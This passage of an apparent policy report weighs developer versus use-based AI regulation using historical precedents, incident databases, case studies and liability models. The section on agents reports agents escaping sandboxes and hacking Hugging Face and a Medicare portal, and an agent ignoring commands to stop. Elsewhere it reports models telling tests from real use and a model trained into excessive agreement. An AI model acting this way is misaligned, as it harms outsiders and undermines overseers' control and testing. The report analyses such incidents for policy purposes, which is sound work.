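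Dividing products among agencies also made the system hard to follow. *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products*, a later White House update, said the system protected health and the environment but acknowledged that its complexity made it hard for the public to understand and for smaller companies to navigate. Under use-based regulation of AI, start-ups that sell one product to hospitals, banks and schools could face the same difficulty, even though this approach is supposed to benefit them.

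A maize variety called StarLink also showed that a rule based on a product's use works only if somebody downstream can keep the product to that use. The EPA had approved StarLink for animal feed but not for people, because of a possible risk of allergies. Farmers and grain merchants had no reliable way to keep it apart from maize meant for people, and in 2000 it turned up in taco shells, which the manufacturers had to recall. Investigators did not confirm any allergic reactions, but the EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone when people might eat them.

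Engineered crops and medicines have not caused a disaster like those that led to the boiler and drug laws. Supporters can credit the regulatory framework, but it is equally possible that genetic engineering was less dangerous than people feared, in which case almost any framework would have looked successful.

### Car, boiler or steel

Earlier technologies usually did harm while they were in use, and the remedy was often a duty on the manufacturer, together with rules for operators. This weakens the argument that governments should regulate only users because accidents happen during use. But it doesn't show that the duty should fall on AI developers. A car or an aircraft is a finished product with a known purpose, so its manufacturer is most like the company that sells the AI scribe.

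Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, compares AI models to steel mills, cloud computing to the railways and AI applications to manufactured goods. The comparison concerns competition between companies, but it is useful for safety too. A steelmaker can't foresee every bridge and knife made from its steel, but it can be honest about the metal's strength, as the 1852 Act required for boiler iron, so that an engineer can choose the right grade. A developer's equivalent duty would be to give integrators accurate documentation.

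Boilers are a better precedent for going further. They have many uses, and ASME's code could apply to most of them because a burst boiler is dangerous in a ship, a laundry or a shoe factory. Some flaws in an AI model are similar, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in an email, because every product built on the model may inherit them. The danger of other flaws depends on the use. For example, an invented diagnosis is dangerous in a patient's record but harmless in a novel.

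AI has no equivalent of the water test, which showed that a boiler could safely withstand more than its working pressure. But unless a model is open-weight, its developer can repair it after customers start using it, which no steelmaker or boilermaker could do.

None of these industries offers a good parallel for a developer whose unreleased model attacks another company's computers. The closest is the deaths of the workers who made the lead additive, because they were harmed before the product reached a customer. But the additive, unlike the model, could not reach another company by itself.

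### Choosing cases, and waiting for deaths

Advocates of control at the source can cite lead and medicines, while advocates of use-based rules can cite electrical wiring and seat-belt laws. Histories of regulation can make this choice of examples more selective. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* repeats a complaint that historians concentrate on successful reforms and neglect failures. One failure was a British law on users, which in 1865 limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of them with a red flag. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896.

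Most of the successful rules came after many deaths. By the end of 1965, the year before Congress passed the federal safety laws, nearly 1.5 million people had died on American roads. Spectacular accidents also influenced lawmakers more than the overall risk did. Langlois and colleagues point out that steamboat explosions killed people at roughly the same rate per mile as cars did for most of the twentieth century, though one rate is per passenger-mile and the other per vehicle-mile. If an AI system can help someone start a pandemic, it would be better to find out before an accident happens.

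Regulating early has its own risks. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour, the House of Representatives considered an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, which many people thought especially dangerous. Up to 1832, low-pressure boiler explosions caused more injuries, so a ban might have moved passengers onto boats that were no safer. In the 1830s the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the problem. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that the water inside turned into explosive hydrogen. Langlois and colleagues suggest that such research may have saved more lives than the inspection laws.

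Congress could have written a useful rule before anyone fully understood why steamboat boilers exploded. Boat crews already knew that explosions were linked to low water. A bill in 1832 would have paid for federal inspections and forbidden crews to raise steam at a stop without enough water in the boiler. It failed, and Congress did not pass similar requirements for another twenty years. In that time, explosions on the western rivers killed about 2,300 people.

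## Where AI has done harm so far

Nobody keeps a complete record of the harm AI has done. Most claims about where it does harm rest on three public collections, which count different things: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### Incidents, hazards and risks

The editors of the AI Incident Database gather news coverage, accept reports from the public and combine reports of the same event into one incident. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political manipulation, with 25. Atherton warns against reading these numbers as rates. Many of the incidents come from Kosovo, for example, because Atherton noticed fake election videos there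 and then searched the local news for earlier ones.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. These included a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts, listed as a hazard, and an incident that combined a security breach by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened out the hazards, grouped repeated stories and merged duplicates of incidents in other databases, which left 6,129 incidents from the OECD since 2016.

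MIT's AI risk repository lists risks that authors have named in documents, whether or not the harm has ever happened. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). In an earlier version with 1,612 risks, authors placed 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it, and gave no clear time for the rest (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*). These percentages reflect what authors worry about, which can differ from how often harms occur. Fraud and manipulation make up 5% of the risks in the repository but about 27% of the real incidents in one MIT analysis.

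The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses language models to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, and its *How is AI harming us?* puts the current number at 1,600. It places only 2% of incidents before deployment and almost all the others after it, which seems to favour regulating use. But the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the two categories only as before and after deployment, without explaining how to treat a developer's internal use. An incident after deployment can also have an earlier cause, because a flaw that a developer introduces in training may hurt nobody until a customer uses the product.

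Careless hospitals and banks do not account for most incidents after deployment either. About half were intentional, and the AI system was most often used to make deepfake videos. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers fewer incidents, attributes 35% of them to malicious actors (57% for 2025) and 22% to system failures and limitations. A duty to test products or train staff would do little to stop a fraudster. The European Union's use-based categories would also miss most of these incidents, since MIT classifies 5% as uses that the AI Act prohibits and 26% as uses that it treats as high-risk. Those percentages are uncertain, because four of the eight language models in an MIT trial initially did worse than chance at assigning the Act's categories.

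Figures by sector are older and cover fewer incidents. Annotators classified a few hundred by hand, using a scheme from CSET. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 82 incidents in information and communication, 28 in transport, 16 in law enforcement, 15 in health and social work and 7 in finance. *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*, an analysis of 1,400 incidents by the software company Paligo, also puts information and communication first, with 25%. Regulators with long experience of a field, such as those for medicine and banking, would therefore deal with few of the recorded incidents. But journalists notice a failure on a social network more easily than one in a hospital ward.

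### What a rising count can hide

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If AI use doubled and the share of harms that journalists reported rose by half, the number of reported harms would triple even though AI had become no more dangerous.

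An incident can also represent one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024, covering two cases. The 12 they found in 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some incidents described many users at once.

Harms that develop slowly are often never recorded as incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. None of the incident records includes a child's own account. Bias in hiring software can be just as hard to notice, because rejected applicants seldom learn how the employer reached its decision.

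Failures inside companies are also likely to go unrecorded. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies responsible reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news coverage will tend to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies, because the news favours human stories and measurable harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a specialist collection of AI agent failures, also has gaps. Its largest block of records comes from one research site, and companies that publish their failures look worse in it than companies that don't.

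The databases probably miss many everyday harms from software in hospitals and offices, as well as incidents at developers, so the gaps affect both sides of the argument. Studying single cases closely is a better way to find out whose decision caused the harm.

### A sepsis alarm and its outside test

The harm from Epic's sepsis tool was hard to notice because a patient whose sepsis the tool missed looked like any other patient diagnosed late. The pattern became clear only when outside researchers compared the tool's alerts with patients' records.

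In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The tool raised an alert in 843 of those cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. It also raised alerts in more than 6,000 stays without sepsis, so only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had often recognised the illness already. The tool identified 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. The study did not measure deaths, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without the tool.

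Epic chose the inputs to its sepsis tool and the definition of sepsis used to train it. Hospitals set the alert threshold within a range Epic recommended, and they could have tested the tool on their own records before relying on it. In 2022 Epic began advising hospitals to train the tool on their own patients' data before using it. The main error was Epic's, but a rule on frontier models would not have covered a specialised product made for a known purpose. A medical device rule could have required an outside test before sale.

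### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a program trained on past claims to give each childcare benefit application a risk score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority later found that using this information was unlawful and discriminatory. These officials didn't learn why an application's score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

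Officials used the score only to choose whom to investigate. They then demanded a full year's benefit back over mistakes as small as a missing signature, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing practice until 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to many parents whom they had wrongly labelled as fraudsters. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

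The tax authority both developed and deployed the program. Its choice of inputs helped determine which parents were harmed, and its recovery policy determined how severely. The authority investigated some parents because of the childcare agency they used, without a high score from the program, so a fairer program would have prevented only part of the harm. Rules on use, such as a duty to explain decisions and a workable right of appeal, address the decisions that did the most damage. The program was also far smaller than general-purpose AI systems, so no compute threshold would have covered it.

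### Chatbots and children

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters, including romantic ones. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She argued that Character.AI had designed its product to make children dependent on it and had failed to protect her son when he wrote about suicide.

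In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

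Most of the disputed decisions were about product design. Character.AI let children use its app, offered characters that simulated romance and had weak safeguards for users in distress. No hospital or school had deployed the app, so a rule for deployers would have applied only to Character.AI.

The underlying model can also contribute to harm. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because training had made the model too eager to agree with users. Age checks and crisis messages are easier to add to a companion app than to the model it runs on, but only the model's developer can correct a tendency that the app inherits from the model's training.

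Lawsuits also depend on the company being able to pay. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as *Futurism* reported in "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy". Future claimants may find, as victims of steamboat explosions did, that the company can't pay them.

### Agents that attacked outside systems

In 2026, developers' own agents harmed outsiders who had never bought or used them. According to the OECD's entry on the Hugging Face breach, it happened during OpenAI's internal security tests. Several agents worked together to escape a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and exploited a vulnerability to break into Hugging Face. They also misused a public wiki. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* describes a chain of actions in which an agent found a weakness, obtained login credentials and moved through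 several systems while pursuing its assigned goal. Testing each output separately could have missed the danger.

An OpenAI agent also broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). MacCarthy and Beier count the breach among badly designed experiments with unreleased models, but a research task sounds closer to ordinary internal use than to a security test. A law that covered only safety testing might therefore miss a similar case.

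Australia's government learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach only in September, according to *Information Age*'s "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). For three months, no database built from news reports could have included it. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

Other incidents involving agents in 2026 began in different settings. The last three rows of the table come from reports that may not have been confirmed.

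| What happened | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Developer's security test | OECD |
| An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal | Research task at the developer | Coker; Health Tech World |
| An agent at Meta gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees without permission to see it | Internal use | Atherton |
| An OpenClaw agent tried to delete a Meta director's emails and ignored commands to stop | One person's own use | Atherton |
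| Meta's support chatbot helped attackers take over Instagram accounts | Customer use | Atherton |

Anthropic has disclosed that its agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". Not all of these cases involved an outside victim.

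In the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, OpenAI chose the task, the agent's access and the barriers around it. Hugging Face and the Australian government could have reduced the danger by fixing weaknesses in their systems, as supporters of resilience would recommend, but they had no say in the experiments. Rules for hospitals, banks or employers would not have helped. These cases are the best evidence so far for giving developers duties that begin before they release a model.

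These incidents are weaker evidence that a catastrophe is close. The known damage was small, and an agent that can enter a statistics portal can't necessarily disable a power grid. Still, the abilities involved are worrying because others could misuse them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told SBS, in *'Literally terrifying'*, that many models can find previously unknown security flaws and do things that criminals would love to do.

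### A thousand small losses or one disaster

Suppose that everyday uses of AI cause 1,000 incidents a year, each costing $100,000, and that there is also a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected yearly costs are:

1,000 × $100,000 = $100 million

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

Suppose a thousand everyday incidents happen each year, and there is a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs 500 times as much as all of them combined. In 99 years out of 100, a database would contain the everyday incidents and no disaster, yet the disaster would account for five sixths of the expected cost. The two expected costs would be equal if the yearly chance of disaster were 0.2%, so the comparison depends heavily on a probability that can't be estimated from the database.

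The cost of everyday harm is uncertain too. If the 1,000 incidents were only a tenth of those that happened, and the others cost as much on average, everyday harm would cost $1 billion a year, twice the expected cost of the disaster. An average can also hide very large losses. The OECD counts as a single incident a romance scam in Taiwan that used AI to change voices and took more than NT$900 million (roughly $30 million) from over 20,000 people. Rating incidents by severity doesn't remove the uncertainty, because experts can disagree. In a pilot study of ten incidents, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that two expert reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on how serious the harm was.

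No AI disaster on the scale of $50 billion has happened. For comparison, a White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya, a destructive computer attack in 2017, at about $10 billion. But the absence of a disaster reveals little about the chance of one. About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the yearly chance had stayed constant over that time, the probability of seeing no disaster would be:

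| Yearly chance of disaster | Probability of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% |

Four years without a disaster are therefore unsurprising at any of these rates, although the highest rate implies 1,000 times as much expected harm as the lowest. The chance has probably changed over that time, since the agents of 2026 can do much that the chatbots of 2022 could not.

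Forecasts narrow the range only slightly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records and 3% among AI experts. A $50 billion disaster must be at least as likely as extinction, so anyone who accepts one of these figures can use it as a lower limit, but neither figure provides an upper limit. Most participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

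Tests can more easily show that a disaster is possible than how likely it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous abilities. Governments therefore face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may be ineffective and hard to remove, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

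Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. By that standard, nobody should put a single number on the yearly chance of an AI disaster. Lawmakers still have to decide how much precaution to take, and they can at least check whether a proposal would make sense across the plausible range.

The benefit of a rule also depends on how much it reduces the danger. With the figures above, a rule that halved everyday harm would save $50 million a year. A rule for developers that cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.95% would save an expected $25 million, but one that cut it to 0.5% would save an expected $250 million.

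## Whether the developer or the deployer can prevent harm more cheaply

A precaution may cost one company a few thousand dollars and another several million, so the value of a rule depends partly on who has to follow it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way is to make the party that could prevent a harm most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider, pay for it. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents. If a $10 guard on a saw would prevent the same injuries as $200 of training for each buyer, the manufacturer should pay for the injuries, even though they happen in buyers' workshops and some buyers are careless.

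### Three failures of an AI scribe

An AI scribe can invent a dosage, a plugin can fetch the wrong patient's record, and a clinician can sign notes without reading them. A hospital could have all three failures, but the cheapest precaution is different for each.

Invented content is fairly common in AI-written clinical notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from such notes. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those errors serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about one serious error every 155 sentences, although the setups were experimental and a commercial scribe may do better or worse. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a hospital trial in which 47%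 of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen invented content, including medicines that nobody had discussed.

The developer can train its model to invent less, which helps every customer, but it doesn't know which dose the doctor named in a particular consultation. The integrator has both the transcript and the draft, so its software can compare them and flag any dose that appears only in the draft. Suppose the integrator serves 400 hospitals and can build this check for $2 million, or $5,000 per hospital. If each hospital built its own for $150,000, the total would be $60 million. The integrator is therefore probably the least-cost avoider for invented doses. Its advantage is smaller if the scribe misreads or mishears the dose. In simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found a 145 mg medicine recorded as 160 mg. If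 the transcript contained the same error, the draft would pass the check, and only someone who knew the right dose could correct it.

Now suppose that two patients are called Maria Santos and the plugin, searching by name, retrieves the wrong one's allergies. The developer's model receives an ordinary list of allergies, with nothing in it to indicate the error. The plugin's maker could prevent the error by having the plugin accept only the patient number from the chart open on the clinician's screen. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that a developer knows its model best but doesn't know a customer's internal rules or how serious a mistake would be there. Wang would let developers limit what models can do and give deployers the final say over consequential actions. The paper promotes Wang's own system for recording such decisions. A deployer with the final say may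 still have no cheap way to prevent harm. For example, a hospital that bought the plugin may be unable to change how it searches.

Experiments suggest that telling clinicians to be careful won't ensure that they check AI output, even though checking seems like their own responsibility. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The AI product was simulated, so the figures may not apply to real scribes.

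*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns that a person can be formally responsible for a note without overseeing it effectively. But *For the record* reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The hospital decides how long appointments last and whether anyone audits signed notes, so it can usually prevent careless signing more cheaply than the clinician can. The integrator can help by highlighting doses and new diagnoses on the review screen.

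| Party | Knows most about | Controls | Ability to pay claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in general | The model, for all customers at once | High for frontier companies |
| Integrator | Differences between transcripts and drafts | Automatic checks and the review screen | Often low, especially for start-ups |
| Hospital | Its patients, staff and workload | Access to records and time for review | Moderate, usually with insurance |
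| Clinician | What the patient said | The signature | Low without insurance |

Ability to pay matters because the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on a company that could not pay the damages. An integrator with $5 million in assets loses the same amount whether a court orders it to pay $5 million or $50 million.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that researchers tend to find that developers are the least-cost avoiders, especially as models become more autonomous or developers know more than their customers. The point about autonomy is plausible, since an AI scribe that orders tests by itself leaves the clinician nothing to review. The general finding is less settled than this suggests. One work cited for it, Price and Cohen's *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2023), would make hospitals liable first because medical AI performs very differently from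 place to place. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also notes that developers of general systems may be so far from the final user that they have few cost-effective ways to prevent claims.

### A developer and a specialist share the work

Giving a duty to one company can change how much others do to prevent harm. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their quality controls because they expect the restaurants to catch bad food.

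Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) model this worry mathematically in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, which they first posted in March 2025 and *PNAS* published in July 2026. They assume that a developer first invests in a general-purpose AI model. A specialist, such as the company that makes the AI scribe, then adds to that investment and sells the product. The two share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either or both. Each firm knows the rules in advance and does whatever earns it the most.

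The full model covers performance as well as safety. In its basic case the two don't affect each other's costs, so safety can be worked out alone. Let *a* be the safety that the developer adds and *b* the safety that the specialist adds, in arbitrary units. Each unit brings in one unit of revenue, because customers will pay more for a safer product. The firms split revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of its own investment:

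developer's profit = ½(a + b) − a²

specialist's profit = ½(a + b) − b²

Each firm's cost is the square of its own safety improvement, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A small increase in *b* earns the specialist half the increase and costs 2*b* times the increase, so the specialist stops at *b* = 0.25, where the two are equal. The developer stops at *a* = 0.25 for the same reason. Total safety is 0.5, and each firm earns ½ × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

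Now suppose that a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is below the 0.5 it already reaches. The law raises what the developer earns if it invests nothing. Without the law, the specialist would then add only 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125. With the law, the specialist has to add 0.4, and the developer earns ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned by investing. The developer therefore stops investing, and total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

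A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, so it prefers to invest nothing once the floor is above 0.375. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product up to a quarter less safe than it would be with no law. A floor of 0.6 makes it safer, but the developer must add about 0.05, because otherwise the specialist would lose money and give up the product. In the full model, the specialist also earns money from performance and can afford to reach 0.6 alone.

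| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Finished product at least 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Finished product at least 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer at least 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| Developer at least 0.5, finished product at least 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

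The last row is better for both firms than having no law. Without a law, each firm pays the full cost of its own investment but gets only half of the revenue, so both invest less than would be best for them jointly. Promising to add 0.5 each wouldn't solve this unless floors on both firms made the promise enforceable. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25 by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it won't invest the extra amount.

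Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general kind, some weak floor backfires whenever the firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a law. A floor can also backfire when the firms negotiate how to split the revenue. In simulations with negotiated shares, however, only a narrow range of floors backfired and the loss of safety was modest, while a wider range of floors imposed on both firms left both better off.

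The result is therefore a reason to avoid weak rules for specialists, but a strict use-based rule can still improve safety. Lawmakers often start from what good companies already do, because such a rule is easier to pass. In this model, that is about the worst minimum standard to set if the rule covers only the specialist.

### What the model leaves out

Laufer and colleagues' model treats safety as a single number, so a specialist can make up for anything the developer fails to do. In a hospital, however, the integrator can add a check for invented doses but can't remove a hidden flaw that came from the AI system's training. If the law required the finished product to be free of such flaws, the developer couldn't leave the work to the integrator. The model also assumes that the specialist can't reduce safety, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that further training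 can weaken an AI system's safeguards.

In the model, safety floors are also perfectly enforced. In practice, an integrator might satisfy an inspector with paperwork alone, and if the developer had meanwhile cut back on safety, the product could fall below the legal minimum.

The basic case has only one developer and one specialist. Laufer and colleagues think that competition between developers could reduce backfiring, because specialists would choose models that were already safe. A developer with many kinds of customer might also hesitate to make its model less safe for banks and law firms just because hospitals had to meet a new standard.

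Backfiring also requires customers who pay for safety. If they don't, neither firm invests in it without a law, so a floor can't make matters worse. A hospital will pay for a model that invents fewer doses, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help make a biological weapon. Laufer and colleagues' model therefore applies more to everyday product safety than to the catastrophic risks that concern many supporters of frontier rules. They did not measure the effect of any actual law, and they present their results as possibilities.

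### Documents and contracts

As a modest minimum, developers could have to give integrators the information they need to do their part. According to Teichmann, the EU's AI Act requires developers to describe a general-purpose model's abilities and limits to the companies that build on it. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, integrators of those systems will have to write instructions for deployers, and deployers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Teichmann would settle unclear cases by considering who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who has the skills to act. A small firm that adapts a model, for example, might have to test its own narrow use while the original developer repairs the underlying model.

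Documents help only if they contain what the next company needs. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that hospitals struggle to check the safety of AI scribes independently because the models are proprietary. Price and Cohen propose holding hospitals liable for negligent injuries within their systems, but shifting liability to a developer that withholds information the hospital needs to adapt and monitor the product. The developer would then have to weigh the benefits of secrecy against the cost of claims.

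*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that the best liability rule depends on whether a court can use the medical record to distinguish an AI's error from a patient's failure to follow advice or the normal course of a disease. Developers may design products with that record in mind. Chan studies AI that acts as a doctor, but the problem is easy to see with an AI scribe because its output is part of the record. If the integrator deletes the recording, a court may be unable to tell whether the scribe invented a dose or the doctor misspoke.

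Companies can also divide the costs by contract. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), the law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to negotiate licences that give developers a fair share of liability, and to resist disclaimers that shift it to users. She thought hospitals had a strong position at the time because so many suppliers wanted their business. When bargaining is easy, a contract can move a duty to whichever company can perform it most cheaply, even if the law first gave it to another. But a small clinic may have to accept a supplier's standard terms, and patients have no part in the negotiation. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) therefore proposes a joint duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly, which developers could not pass on to deployers or users by contract.

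### Joint liability and insurance

If several companies contributed to an injury, the law has to decide how much the victim can collect from each. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, with one defendant 1% at fault and another 98% at fault. Under proportionate liability, the defendants owe $1,000 and $98,000, so the victim gets only $1,000 if the second defendant is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from either defendant.

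Joint liability protects patients from an integrator that can't pay, but it may also make a developer pay for mistakes it could hardly have prevented. The developer might then check its customers more carefully, charge hospitals more or refuse to serve them. In certain discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers in proportion to their fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of negligence, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

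Proportionate liability depends on juries dividing fault sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or to the person using the AI, who in the hospital example is the clinician. Where the law denies all compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault, the patient could receive no compensation. The participants answered online and did not deliberate with other jurors, so a real jury might reach a different result.

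Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims if blame shifts in court, but it wouldn't by itself make the original developer improve its model.

Insurance can make liability credible for a company with too few assets to pay damages, and an insurer can charge less if the company takes precautions. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* draws on nuclear power to propose making frontier developers liable for catastrophic accidents and requiring them to carry insurance. However, nuclear law generally places liability on the plant's operator and shields the reactor's manufacturer. A developer that runs its model on its own computers resembles the operator, but one that publishes an open-weight model is closer to the manufacturer. Without a record of past AI disasters, insurers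 could set premiums far too high or too low.

### Companies that change a model

An integrator that trains a model further becomes a downstream developer, and it can weaken the original developer's safeguards. Lawmakers have to decide when to treat the altered model as the integrator's own. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest doing so if the alteration took more than a third as much computation as training the original. For the scribe's model, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about 5,000 times what further training on a billion tokens of clinical notes would take.

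This threshold protects small firms from duties they can't perform, but it misses cheap changes that make a model more dangerous. Teichmann suggests considering how far the alteration changed the model's behaviour, or whether the company adapted it for a high-risk use. A test of behaviour would detect weakened safeguards better, but someone would have to test the model before and after each change. The original developer can do this fairly cheaply if customers train the model through its own service, and it can refuse to run a version that fails. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that anyone has changed it, so only the company that made the change can test it.

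## How long limits on frontier models can hold

A law that stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model protects people only until somebody else offers a model with the same abilities. If that takes ten years, hospitals, banks and governments would have time to prepare, but three months would help only those who could act very quickly.

### How a capability spreads

Each year chips improve and researchers find training methods that need less computation, so more companies can afford to build a given capability from scratch. A company can also save money by distillation, which means sending a stronger model large numbers of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. The Stanford team that imitated ChatGPT used this method. A developer can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, but it must still provide answers to its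 paying customers.

Someone who steals a model's parameters avoids the cost of training it. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers, and they expect some security improvements, such as protecting the hardware supply, to take years. A ban on releasing a model does not prevent theft, so security rules are needed too.

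Open-weight release is the easiest way for everyone else to get an advanced model, because the developer pays for the training and gives the result away. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has downloaded it can keep and share it. Users can also remove its safeguards by training it further. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist such tampering ten times better than safeguards added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

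### The gap between closed and open-weight models

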